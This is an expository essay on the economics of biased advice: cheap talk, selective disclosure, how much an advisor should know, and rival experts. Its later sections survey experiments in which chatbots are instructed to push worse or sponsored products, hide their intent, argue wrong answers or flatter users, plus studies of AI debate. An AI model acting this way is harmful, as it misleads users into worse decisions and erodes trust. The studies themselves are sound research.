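Good's theorem no longer applies to a listener who does not discount selective evidence. The judge in the earlier example starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts at 50%. Suppose a forensic test always incriminates the guilty and wrongly incriminates one innocent person in five. The prosecutor has four laboratories run it independently. The court has time for only one report, and he submits an incriminating one if he has any. Similarly, in Milgrom's sales model, if the buyer can take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones.

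The judge believes that the report she sees is the only one, so she takes an incriminating result to mean that guilt is 68% likely, and she convicts. But an innocent defendant has a 59% chance that at least one of the four laboratories will wrongly incriminate him. Of 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 who are guilty and about 41 of the 70 who are innocent. Although every report she reads is genuine, she is right about 59% of the time, compared with the 70% she would have managed with no evidence.

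A judge who knew that the prosecutor had picked the report from a set of four would estimate a 42% chance of guilt and acquit, so she would be right 70% of the time. If she saw all four reports, she would convict an innocent defendant only when every laboratory had made the same mistake, and she would be right 99.9% of the time.

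## How more knowledge in an advisor with other aims can hurt

The apple seller and the prosecutor could choose what to reveal, but the law or the listener's checks prevented them from lying. Often, nothing prevents an advisor from lying. A manager who says her project needs $700,000 may need less but want that much. Economists call a message cheap talk if the advisor loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. A listener can still learn something from cheap talk if the advisor's aims are close enough to his own. But when their aims differ, he may learn less from a well-informed advisor than from a less informed one.

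### Why a biased advisor's reports become coarse

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). As an illustration, suppose the owner of a firm must decide how much money to give a project. The project needs between 0 and 1 million dollars, with every amount equally likely, and only the manager knows the figure. The owner wants to give exactly what the project needs, and his loss is the square of his error, measured in millions. The manager wants the project to get 0.1 million more than it needs, and her loss is the square of the difference between what it gets and that higher figure. The owner knows that her bias is 0.1.

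If the owner took his advisor's figures at face value, she would ask for 0.5 whenever the project needed 0.4. If he subtracted 0.1 from every request, she would ask for 0.6. She can offset any correction he makes, so there is no equilibrium with exact reports.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the manager can say only whether the need is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". The owner responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the project needs 0.2, the manager would like 0.3. She would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would bring in 0.65. She truthfully says "low" because 0.15 is much closer to what she wants.

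The cutoff is 0.3 because a manager whose project needs exactly that much must be indifferent between the two messages. With a cutoff of t, she wants t + 0.1, and the two grants are t/2 and (t + 1)/2. They are equally far from what she wants when

(t + 0.1) − t/2 = (t + 1)/2 − (t + 0.1)

which gives t = 0.3. The average squared error within a range of length L is L²/12, so the owner's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. With no advice it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, and with full disclosure it would be zero.

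Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, derives a rule for how many messages such an advisor can credibly use. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which here is 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. The same rule gives the results for other biases:

| Bias | Most messages possible | Principal's expected loss |
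|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

An advisor with only one message conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that advisors report ranges for a broad class of preferences, and that under further assumptions the principal does better when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria with such reports exist and gave a correct one.

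The table assumes that the two parties reach the most informative equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the owner ignores the manager, so she has no reason to say anything useful. In this example, both prefer the informative one. The vagueness hurts the manager too. Her expected loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit to reporting the exact figure.

The table also assumes that the manager speaks once. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work by Krishna and Morgan in which a second round of talk, combined with a lottery that neither side controls alone, keeps advice useful up to a bias of about 0.35 instead of 0.25. The paper also shows that even longer conversations help more when the bias is intermediate.

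### A better-informed advisor who is worth less

Crawford and Sobel's manager knows everything from the start. Green asked what happens when an advisor's knowledge improves. His example uses the payoff table from the discussion of Good's theorem, and the advisor now has payoffs of her own:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | Principal 2, advisor 4 | 0 for both |
| Act B | 0 for both | Principal 4, advisor 2 |

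The principal and the advisor both want A in state 1 and B in state 2, but they may not know which state they are in. As before, the principal prefers A only if the probability of state 1 is above 2/3, while the advisor prefers A if it is above 1/3. They therefore disagree whenever the probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

At first the advisor makes one of two equally likely observations. One raises the probability of state 1 to 3/4 and the other lowers it to 1/4. Neither probability falls in the range where she and the principal disagree, so she reports honestly and the principal gets 2.25, as before.

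Now suppose she can look more closely whenever her first observation points to state 2. The closer look rules out state 1 half the time and leaves the two states equally likely the other half.

| Probability of state 1 | How often | Principal wants | Advisor wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/2 | A | A |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | B | A |
| 0 | 1/4 | B | B |

In the middle case she now wants A, so she reports what she would have reported at 3/4. The principal hears that report three-quarters of the time, and state 1 is the true one in two-thirds of those cases. That leaves him exactly indifferent between A and B, each of which is worth 4/3. In the remaining quarter of cases he takes B and gets 4. His expected payoff is therefore

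3/4 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 4 = 2

which is what he would get with no advisor at all.

An honest advisor with the same finer knowledge would still give the principal an expected payoff of 2.25. B is his best act in both the middle and the bottom case, so distinguishing them doesn't help him. The advisor with other aims can use the distinction to tell when she would prefer A. If the principal follows her reports, her expected payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.5. The principal loses because their aims differ, and that difference had no effect on the decision while she knew too little to act on it.

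The principal does worse than with a less-informed advisor but no worse than with none, since he can still ignore her advice. But his payoff can fall below 2 if he doesn't know that her observations have improved. Suppose the closer look leaves a 40% chance of state 1 in five cases out of eight and rules it out in the other three. She still recommends A when the chance is 40%. A principal who thinks she has only her original two observations keeps following her advice and gets 1.75.

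Green's result holds even if the principal can commit in advance to how he will respond to each report, including by tossing a coin. With two acts and two states, he can do no better than ignoring the advisor or letting her choose the act, whichever is better for him.

Green also proved that better information never hurts this principal if the advisor has only two possible observations both before and after the improvement. In Green's setting, then, making a yes-or-no test more accurate can't hurt the principal, though adding an "inconclusive" result might. The example suggests why, since improving a two-way observation pushes the two probabilities further apart, say from 3/4 and 1/4 to 9/10 and 1/10. This moves them further from the range where the parties disagree, and the principal's payoff rises to 2.7. Here a probability can land in that range only if the improvement adds a third possible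 observation. The theorem holds for any number of acts and states, but it covers few real advisors, since most can observe more than two things.

Green and Stokey (2007), in *A two-person game of information transmission*, study a more general game in which the two parties may also start with different probabilities. They too find that better information may fail to improve welfare, and they give conditions under which it does improve it. They had already issued the work as a discussion paper in March 1980.

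Sometimes the advisor loses too. In a comment printed with Green's paper, the economist Andrew Postlewaite describes two acts that each benefit one party or the other, depending on details of the state. While the advisor knows only roughly which state holds, one of these acts has good odds for both parties, and she recommends it honestly. Once she knows the details, any of them that benefits her gives the principal nothing, so he can no longer use her advice about them. Both can end up worse off than when she knew less. Similarly, Hirshleifer's farmers could strike a bargain only while neither knew who would need it.

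### How much a biased advisor should know

If more knowledge can hurt, some intermediate amount may be best. In *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, Fischer and Stocken (2001) modeled an advisor with misaligned incentives and found that the quality of what she communicates peaks while her information is still imperfect.

Suppose the manager learns only which fifth of the scale the project's need falls in. If it falls between 0.2 and 0.4, her best estimate of the need is 0.3, and she would like a grant of 0.4. An honest report gets her 0.3, and claiming the next fifth up gets her 0.5. Both are 0.1 away from the grant she wants, so she has no reason to lie. The owner then learns the right fifth every time, and his expected loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.003. His expected loss with the fully informed manager was 0.031, more than nine times as much.

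A fully informed manager would not always give those five reports truthfully. When the project needed 0.39, she would want 0.49 and would claim the next fifth. The less-informed manager cannot tell which cases are near the top of each range, so she cannot exaggerate only in those. She gains too, because her expected loss falls from 0.041 to 0.013. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, also find cases in which adding noise to a fully informed advisor's information helps both sides.

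Limiting what the advisor knows can even be better than letting her decide. If the owner let the fully informed manager decide, she would always give the project 0.1 too much, and his loss would be 0.01, which is less than 0.031 but three times the loss with the five ranges. Earlier work by Dessein had found that a principal does better to delegate to a perfectly informed expert than to listen to her, as long as their preferences are not too far apart. *Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) shows that the ranking reverses if the principal can restrict how precise the expert's information is, without learning what it contains.

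The principal has to be sure the restriction works. If the manager secretly learned the exact need while the owner went on trusting her five reports, his loss would rise from 0.003 to about 0.011. If he then found out and stopped trusting them, they could do no better with a single message than the two vague reports, and his loss would be 0.031. The remedy is therefore easier to apply to someone who sees only the figures she is given than to a urologist, who brings years of training to every scan.

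An advisor may also limit her own knowledge. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model an advisor who must pay for whatever she learns, and finds that she passes all of it on in every equilibrium. Roughly, a distinction she would not report cannot affect the decision, so she has no reason to pay for it. The principal may still learn little, because the advisor's bias limits what is worth finding out. The result does not cover knowledge that the advisor already has or gets for free.

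More elaborate schemes let the principal learn more. In Ivanov's *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, the principal sets a series of tests. Only the advisor sees each result, and she reports it before the principal chooses the next test. With a suitable sequence of tests, she reports truthfully throughout, and the principal can learn the state as precisely as he likes over part of its range.

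Ivanov and Sam, in *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, show that a principal can even elicit everything, however large the bias, by secretly randomizing between two ways of informing the advisor. To see how this could work, suppose the manager reads the project's need from a dial, and the owner has tossed a coin to decide whether the dial runs forwards or backwards. Only he knows the result, so a reading of 0.3 means to her a need of either 0.3 or 0.7. If she overstates the reading by d, she raises the grant by d half the time and lowers it by d the other half. With a bias of b, her expected loss is

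½(d − b)² + ½(d + b)² = d² + b²

This is smallest when d is zero, so she reports the reading exactly. The owner knows which way the dial runs and therefore learns exactly what the project needs. But this arrangement fails if she has any idea what the project needs, because she can then guess which way to shift the figure.

### When the principal knows something too

Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that a principal who distrusts an advisor can end up worse off by learning more himself. In her example the state is 0, ½ or 1, each equally likely, and the advisor wants a decision ⅓ higher than the state. Losses are again squared errors.

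When the principal has no information of his own, he can learn from the advisor whether the state is 0. He chooses 0 if she says it is and ¾ otherwise. When the state is 0, the advisor would like ⅓, which is closer to 0 than to ¾, so she tells the truth. The principal's expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

Now the principal gets a private signal that shows the correct state 70% of the time and a neighbouring one otherwise. Suppose the state is 0 and the advisor says it is not. The principal's signal will probably read 0, and he will conclude that the state must be ½, since a state of 1 never produces that signal. He then chooses ½, which is only ⅙ above what the advisor wants. His signal has made lying safer for her by moving his decision closer to the truth. She therefore lies, he stops believing her, and he must rely on the signal alone. His expected loss rises to 6/85, or about 0.071.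 If she had stayed honest, her report and his signal together would have reduced it to about 0.028.

Like the manufacturer who saw her rival's output, he would do better if he could prove that he had not looked at the signal. But the advisor has no reason to believe a promise to ignore it, because once she has spoken, using the signal can only improve his decision.

The later version, Moreno de Barreda (2024), uses a model with a continuous state to show that if the principal's private signal is precise enough, communication ends altogether, whatever the advisor's bias. A private signal also makes the principal's response less predictable, which gives a cautious advisor a reason to be more precise, but this effect is then too weak to preserve communication. A signal that precise is valuable in itself, so the principal does not always lose. Moreno de Barreda cites a model by Lai in which the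 principal knows only whether the state lies above or below some point. The advisor again becomes less forthcoming, but the principal still gains on balance. She also cites a model by Olszewski in which the advisor cares about seeming honest. There, private information helps because the principal can use it to catch lies.

### When the principal cannot undo the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an owner who learned what the manager most wanted could subtract 0.1 to get the decision that was best for him, so the manager has to be vague. When an advisor knows several things that the principal doesn't, the principal may be unable to make such a correction, and the advisor can then be more precise.

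Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods and earns the same from either, and a customer will buy at most one. Each good's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of keeping his money. If the seller knew the value of only one good, she could tell him nothing useful, because she would praise it whatever its value. If she knows both values, she can credibly say which good is better, since she doesn't care which he buys. The extra knowledge raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the customer better off as well.

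In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study an advisor who knows far more than this. For example, a patient might be choosing how much to change his treatment. The outcome is how far above his target his blood pressure ends up, so he wants it to be 0. He knows that it will be 2 if he changes nothing, and that larger changes lower it on average but make it less certain. His doctor knows exactly what every change would do, but she wants the outcome to be 0.3, so her bias is 0.3.

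Formally, the outcome follows a Brownian motion, a path that drifts in one direction while wandering at random. Suppose that for each unit of change, the outcome falls by 1 on average and its variance grows by 1. A patient deciding alone would make a change of 1.5 units. He would expect an outcome of 0.5, and his expected loss would be 0.5² plus a variance of 1.5, or 1.75.

The doctor recommends the smallest change that brings the outcome to exactly 0.3. The patient knows that this is her ideal and not his. He also knows that some larger change would suit him better, but not which one. If he goes x units beyond her recommendation, his expected loss is

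(0.3 − x)² + x

The first term falls as he gets closer to his target on average, and the second rises with the uncertainty. The loss is 0.09 at x = 0 and 0.14 at x = 0.1, so he does exactly what she recommends. He does so whenever the bias is at most half the ratio of the variance to the drift, a threshold of 0.5 in this example.

Aybas and Callander distinguish an expert's influence, which is how far her information shapes the decision, from her power, which is how far the outcome favours her. Crawford and Sobel's advisor has some influence but no power, because the principal always chooses what is best for himself given her vague report. This doctor has the maximum of both. She gets the outcome she would have chosen herself, as Weber feared officials would. Yet the patient is far better off for having asked her, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 1.75 on his own. His loss from her power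 is the square of her bias, so it is small when their aims are close.

With a bias of 0.8, the patient would go 0.3 units further than the doctor recommended. A doctor who expected this would adjust her advice to offset it, and her recommendations would no longer be precise. Precise recommendations can still work with a larger bias if the range of possible treatments is limited. The recommended change may then be the best available for both of them, so that any larger change would make things worse, and the patient cannot tell whether it is. But if the doctor's ideal outcome were worse for the patient than changing nothing, this uncertainty would not keep him to her recommendations, even with a limited range.

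## Whether people notice that advice is slanted

Most of the models so far assume that the listener knows what the advisor wants and discounts her reports by the right amount. The patient did this when he stopped following his urologist after noticing how often she called slow tumours aggressive. Many recent tests of that assumption use AI advisors, partly because a researcher can tell a chatbot to favour one answer while keeping everything else the same.

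### A choice with one wrong answer

It is usually hard to show that slanted advice led someone to a bad decision, because tastes and luck also matter. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice in which one option is always worse. Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods and decided once how much to put into an index fund every period, with a minimum of 15 units. The investor saw the fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index, only after making this decision. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

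Someone who invests x units a period ends up with the growth of the index multiplied by

(x − 2) × 0.91 with A, or (x − 6) × 0.97 with B

A is ahead 43.7 to 42.7 at 50 units, and B is ahead 91.2 to 89.2 at 100 units. Both grow at the same rate, so A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units and B is better for anyone investing more, whatever the market does.

In the four main treatments, 300 investors chose without advice and three groups of 600 had an advisor:

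- The first group chatted with a neutrally presented "AI advisor", built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A random draw decided which provider it had instructions to promote, and the investors knew nothing of these instructions.
- The second group used the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. They knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice.
- The third group took advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if they chose the provider picked by the draw. They knew that the advisor had a bonus at stake.

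The researchers did not tell the second and third groups how large the bonus was or which provider would trigger it. They also ran a smaller, exploratory treatment in which 200 investors consulted people who worked as financial advisors.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The table shows the share who did so with each kind of advisor.

| Advisor | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
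|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Because the provider it promoted was chosen at random, its recommendation didn't indicate which was better. An investor who knew this would have used any explanation the chatbot gave of the fees and ignored its recommendation. Averaged over the two cases, about 61% of investors with the neutral chatbot chose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advisor. The chatbot could have given much better advice, since it identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to.

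The paid lay advisors also swayed people in both directions, but the bank's chatbot beat them by 9.9 points when promoting the better provider and by 13.6 when promoting the worse one. The professionals came in between, though that treatment had too few investors to say much about the gap. AI and human advisors exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and based their arguments mostly on fees. GPT-5 mini, working from transcripts that didn't identify which advisors were human, rated the AI's as more persuasive, and its ratings statistically account for much of the difference. But investors knew whether they were talking to an AI, and some may have been responding to that.

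Even investors who did well without advice were easy to mislead. Among those for whom B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone would protect people. But many of these investors may have chosen B for its lower percentage fee, without working out which option was better. That would help explain why only 28.1% of investors for whom A was better chose it without advice. People who only compare percentages may be easier to sway than people who have done the calculation.

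Few investors seem to have realized that they had received bad advice. Investors rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when the neutral chatbot steered them towards the worse provider, and 4.08 when it steered them towards the better one. They also had little reason to check, because at average market growth the wrong choice cost an investor less than 10 pence. People might take more care with their savings, but Greubel and colleagues cite research by Egan on brokers who sell real investors a more expensive version of a product, with no offsetting benefit, when that version pays the broker more.

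### What disclosure changes

On average, investors followed the bank's chatbot as closely as the neutral one, even though they knew the bank had an interest in their choice. They did not know which provider the bank favoured, so they could not tell which way to correct, but they could still have given the recommendation less weight.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a disclosure that did show which way the advice was slanted. About 2,000 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue in which one title in five had been randomly designated as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of readers chose one, close to what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled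 each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2% could easily be chance.

Without the labels, only 22% of readers the chatbot tried to persuade reported any steering. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 15% reported steering, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book.

These readers may not have lost much. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, readers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as other readers did. Unlike choosing the worse index fund, then, ignoring a "Sponsored" label was not clearly a mistake here.

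The loss is clearer when the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as an unsponsored one after mild encouragement from the operator. Users can largely prevent this with a short request for a table, but only if they think to make it. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

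Disclosure can also change what the advisor says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisors who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was high. When the estimators knew this, the advisors exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned, and that they also inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, as Crawford and Sobel's manager did.

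Showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy while hiding its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added almost no information, since 98% of those who never saw it also knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

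The third group learned the chatbot's position, its method and its secrecy together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. It also does not show that people discounted the advice by the right amount, because the policy questions had no correct answer. The coin advisors exaggerated in response to disclosure, but this chatbot could not, because it had no information about which disclosure each person had seen.

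### Silence and feedback

Grossman's apple buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this kind of reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. That player earned more the higher the other player guessed, while the guesser earned more for being accurate. Players reported high numbers and withheld low ones, although every player with a number above 1 would have had a reason to report it if guessers had assumed the worst about silence. Many guessers instead guessed too high when told nothing. The silent players had predicted this accurately, and they earned more by withholding low numbers than they would have by reporting them.

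The guessers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback on the true numbers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that feedback matters in the same way when an advisor argues for wrong answers. Their participants first answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people went along 67% of the time with a chatbot that had always been right, and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had learned nothing useful about which chatbot to trust.

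In these experiments, people tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at the start and cut back only when they saw it make mistakes. The questions were deliberately hard, and a separate group of students answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants had little chance of catching the errors on their own. People never get clear feedback on many real decisions, including the cancer patient's choice of treatment.

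### Advice that aims to please

An advisor with nothing to sell may still slant its advice to make the listener feel well served. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that is better informed about the state of the world than the person it advises, and whose payoff depends on both accuracy and how well off that person feels. The AI therefore slants its answers towards what the person would like to believe.

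Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all proposed policies work, that the AI can identify which ones, and that a supporter hopes they all do. The AI reports every success correctly but also reports 40% of the failures as successes. Out of 100 policies, it therefore reports 70 successes, of which 50 are real. A sophisticated supporter, who knows that the AI misreports some failures and how often, gives each of the 70 about a 71% chance of working. He still expects 50 successes in all, so his beliefs are not biased, but he cannot tell which 20 of the 70 are failures.

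A supporter who takes the answers at face value believes all 70 policies work. An equally trusting opponent, who hopes the policies fail, gets the opposite slant and believes only 30 work. They started with the same prior, asked the same AI about the same policies, and differed only in which answer they hoped to hear.

Egorov and Sonin reach both results in their model. Sophisticated listeners filter out the predictable slant but still learn less, because the AI's messages respond less to the facts. Listeners who underestimate the AI's motive mistake its accommodation of their preferences for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs and they drift apart. Better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice. Sophistication is less reliable protection, because it can make the messages worse even as it improves how people interpret them. Contrary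 to the usual worry about echo chambers, the slant does less harm to people who already believe what they would like to be true than to those whose preferences and prior beliefs diverge. The paper also proposes a way to measure how closely an AI's answers follow the facts.

Ordinary chatbots flatter their users, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people decided better after talking to one. Their 1,510 American participants faced tasks such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a chat. Of the considerations the standard chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. Yet people moved away from their leanings on average, and the gap between those who had leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer,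 their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to widen the gap between the two groups.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery. A more flattering version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, did not narrow the gap between the camps. It also reduced errors by less than the standard version, though not always significantly, and made people more certain of their answers. One would expect this combination if people mistook agreement for information. However, they were not entirely fooled, since they rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable.

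Some other studies report harm from flattery, but few compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a flattering AI than after talking to one designed to avoid flattery. That comparison does not show what people would have done on their own.

### Persuasion with accurate and inaccurate claims

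A chatbot can give slanted advice that is largely accurate, like the prosecutor who submitted one laboratory report out of four. An automated fact-check of the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment rated 95.7% of its claims as accurate. In a 2025 experiment that used the same instructions with an older model, GPT-4o, the figure was 62%. Better models may be able to persuade with far fewer falsehoods.

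People are not good at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world debating champions. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI systems shifted opinions on policy by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

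The effect of a single conversation mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who consults the same system every day would have less time between conversations to return to their earlier view.

The same persuasive ability can correct mistakes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans estimated their political opponents' views on environmental policy, then talked for ten minutes to a chatbot playing a typical opponent. Afterwards, participants estimated those views more accurately and felt warmer towards the other side. Accuracy improved more among Democrats, whose first estimates had been further off.

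In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade them while remaining truthful. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and about a third abandoned it entirely.

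Before the conversation, some participants had read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version reduced the correction by 28%, and only 22% of those who read it abandoned their misconception. Warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing harder, and so held on to more of a belief that the economists consider false. Unlike the index-fund investors, who trusted a slanted advisor too much, they discounted truthful advice because they had been told that its source was slanted.

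## How to get truthful reports from an advisor who knows more

A principal who can't tell when advice is slanted can try to remove the advisor's incentive to slant it. In their dictionary entry *Cheap Talk*, Krishna and Morgan (2018) list longer conversations, additional experts and contracts as ways to get better information from a biased expert. An advisor may also tell the truth to protect its reputation or because it fears being checked.

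### Advisors who want opposite things

When the prosecutor could choose which one of four laboratory reports to submit, a trusting judge was right only 59% of the time. If a defence lawyer sees the same four reports and may also submit one, the judge is right 99.9% of the time, the same as if she saw all four. This is because the test never clears a guilty defendant, so a single report that clears the defendant proves innocence. The judge doesn't have to consider how either side chose its report.

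Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when this kind of competition brings out all the relevant facts. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want, because she can treat silence as bad news, as the apple buyers did. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for her lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

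A second prosecutor would not have helped the judge, because he would also have submitted an incriminating report. Even with lawyers on opposing sides, the judge can make mistakes if their evidence shares an error. Suppose one innocent defendant in five has a contaminated sample, and all four laboratories test the same sample. The defence then has no favourable test result for 14 of the 70 innocent defendants, so the judge is right only 86% of the time.

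These lawyers cannot forge reports, and opposed interests are harder to exploit when advisors can say anything. Suppose the owner of the firm in the earlier example also asks his finance director, who knows what the project needs but wants to give it 0.1 million less. She and the manager report at the same time, and if their figures match, he grants that amount. If the manager says 0.5 and the finance director says 0.4, he cannot split the difference without rewarding lies. A manager whose project needs 0.4 would gain by claiming 0.5, and a finance director who knows that it needs 0.5 would gain by claiming 0.4. To deter both lies, he must grant at most 0.3 or at least 0.6.

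That response makes sense only if the two figures lead him to believe that the need lies well outside them. In a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) considers such equilibria implausible and shows that they break down if the experts have even a tiny chance of making a mistake.

If both advisors want 0.1 more than the project needs, the owner can grant the lower of their two figures, so that neither can raise the grant alone. But if they agree beforehand to add 0.1 each, both get exactly what they want.

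The order in which experts speak also matters. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let the second expert hear the first, and found that the principal never learns everything. Consulting a second expert always helps him if the two have opposite biases, but never if their biases run the same way. By contrast, in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a principal who can commit in advance to an "element of surprise" can benefit from a second expert who is just as biased as the first, and he prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

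Rival advisors can reveal more when a decision has several parts. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while opponents argued almost entirely about jobs and the economy. Battaglini uses this debate to introduce a model in which each expert provides useful information about some aspect of the decision.

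*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the method with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. The policymaker lets the right-wing analyst's report alone determine education spending and the left-wing analyst's report alone determine military spending, and gives healthcare the rest. The right-wing analyst can move money only between education and healthcare, so he has no reason to misreport how much education needs. Battaglini (2002) proves that with more than one issue, two experts can almost always reveal everything, however strongly their aims conflict with the policymaker's.

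The policymaker must know each analyst's bias to decide whom to ask about what. The analysts' recommendations may also add up to more than the budget. If the budget is 100 and one analyst recommends 60 for the military and another recommends 60 for education, at least one has lied, but the policymaker can't tell which. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the options are limited in this way, analysts can still reveal everything they know if their biases are small, but not if their biases are large and point in dissimilar directions.

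### One AI advisor or two

AI researchers have tested rival advisors on judges who know less than the advisors. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks an answer. Researchers usually compare this with a single system that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate. Many of the human judges' errors with a single advisor occurred because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence.

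In some of those experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having judges answer the question directly.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among judges who heard two opposed advisors and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard one.

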